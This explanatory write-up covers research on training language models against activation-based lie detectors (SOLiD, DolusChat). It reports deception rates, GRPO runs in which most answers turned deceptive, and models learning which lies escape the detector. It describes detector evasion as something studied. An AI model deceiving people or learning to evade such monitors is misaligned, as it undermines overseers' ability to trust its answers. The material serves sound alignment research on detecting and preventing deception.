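The experiments simulated the reviewers with a formula. A truthful answer has a reward of 1, a lie that the detector misses has 2, and a lie that it catches has −1. The chance that the reviewers prefer the lie to the truth is

P(lie preferred) = e^(reward of lie) / (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth))

| Lie | Reward of lie | Reward of truth | Chance that the lie wins |
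|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | 2 | 1 | 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 73% |
| Detected | −1 | 1 | 1/(1 + e²) = 12% |

Cundy and Gleave put the chance that a detected lie beats the truth at 5 per cent, but their formula gives about 12 per cent. FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), puts the chance that the truth beats a detected lie at 88 per cent, which matches the formula. The 5 per cent may come from comparing the two lies with each other, because 1/(1 + e³) is 4.7 per cent.

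These rewards leave an undetected lie as the best possible answer. But a model that can't predict which lies the detector will miss has to go by the average. If the detection rate is t, the average reward for lying is

−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

which is less than the 1 for telling the truth whenever t is above one third. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, lying earns −0.4 on average, and the simulated reviewers prefer the lie in only 24 per cent of pairs.

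Cundy and Gleave used the detector only for labelling, then trained the model with either DPO or GRPO. For GRPO, they first trained a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then used its scores for the language model's new answers as the reward. The detector took only the original model's activations as input, so no gradient passed through it in either case.

### When the trained models were honest

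GPT-4o judged whether each trained model's answers contradicted the facts in the prompt, and it agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time. This measure did not use the lie detector, so a model could not score as honest just by evading it.

| Training | Detection rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 22% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |
| DPO | About 90% | Under 10% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
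| GRPO, strongest KL penalty | About 68% | About 25% |

With DPO, fewer than 25 per cent of answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. The original model already deceived in 22 per cent of its answers, often when the prompt said that someone was forcing it to lie, so a figure below 25 per cent does not by itself show an improvement. The 15 per cent in the table is only weak evidence of one, because it comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of 3.6 points. The results at detection rates of 90 per cent and above are much clearer. DPO depended little on the KL penalty.

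GRPO produced honest models if the detector was accurate enough or the KL penalty strong enough. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, deception stayed below 25 per cent at detection rates above 80 per cent. In some other GRPO runs, more than 85 per cent of the trained model's answers were deceptive.

The reference model for the KL penalty is Llama after brief supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and it rarely lied. Some of the honesty in the last row of the table therefore comes from the reference model rather than the detector. At a detection rate of about 90 per cent, changing the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The labels seem to have been enough to keep the model honest at that rate, because they marked few lies as the preferred answer.

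The lie detector's scores are consistent with this for the GRPO model with a 95 per cent detection rate, whose answers had about the same distribution of scores as the truthful answers in DolusChat. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90 per cent and training with DPO or a similar method that doesn't learn from the model's own new answers. They also recommend a strong KL penalty towards a model known to be honest and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

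### Larger models and mismatched detectors

Cundy and Gleave tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, extended the range to 405 billion. The trend could have gone either way, because lies are easier to read from the activations of larger models, but larger models might also be better at learning which lies the reviewers miss.

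Larger models produced less undetected deception when the detection rate was at least 80 per cent. At 99 per cent, the share of answers that were deceptive and escaped the detector fell from 34 per cent in the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent in the largest. Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar decline. However, 14 per cent is higher than the 8 per cent that Cundy and Gleave found in a much smaller model with a less sensitive detector. The absolute rates evidently depend on details of the training, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the rates themselves.

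Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on data from outside DolusChat, since a developer may have no labelled lies for the task. These detectors kept the trained model just as honest but raised many more false alarms. The table gives the share of truthful answers flagged when the detectors catch 90 per cent of lies.

| Model | Detector trained on DolusChat | Detectors trained on other data |
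|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.3% | 3.7–14% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.9% | 43–67% |

Wrongly flagging 0.3 per cent of 60,000 truthful answers causes 180 unnecessary reviews. Flagging 67 per cent causes about 40,000, so the detector no longer saves much work. The detector also flagged too many truthful answers when it was trained on other models' answers and then applied to the model's own. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high detection rates. Training it on the model's own answers reduced the problem.

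A variant called SOLiD-Defer stops using the expensive reviewers once the detector exists, and instead gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. With 60,000 pairs, a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this saves 48,600 reviews. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it worked almost as well as ordinary SOLiD when false alarms were rare. When false alarms are common, it penalises many truthful answers, so a mismatched detector would do more harm than in ordinary SOLiD.

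All the SOLiD experiments use DolusChat, where every lie contradicts something in the prompt. A monitor that reads the conversation can spot these lies, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect it to outperform a probe. A model that lies about something only it knows would be a harder test, and they propose studying cases where the lie can't be detected from the text.
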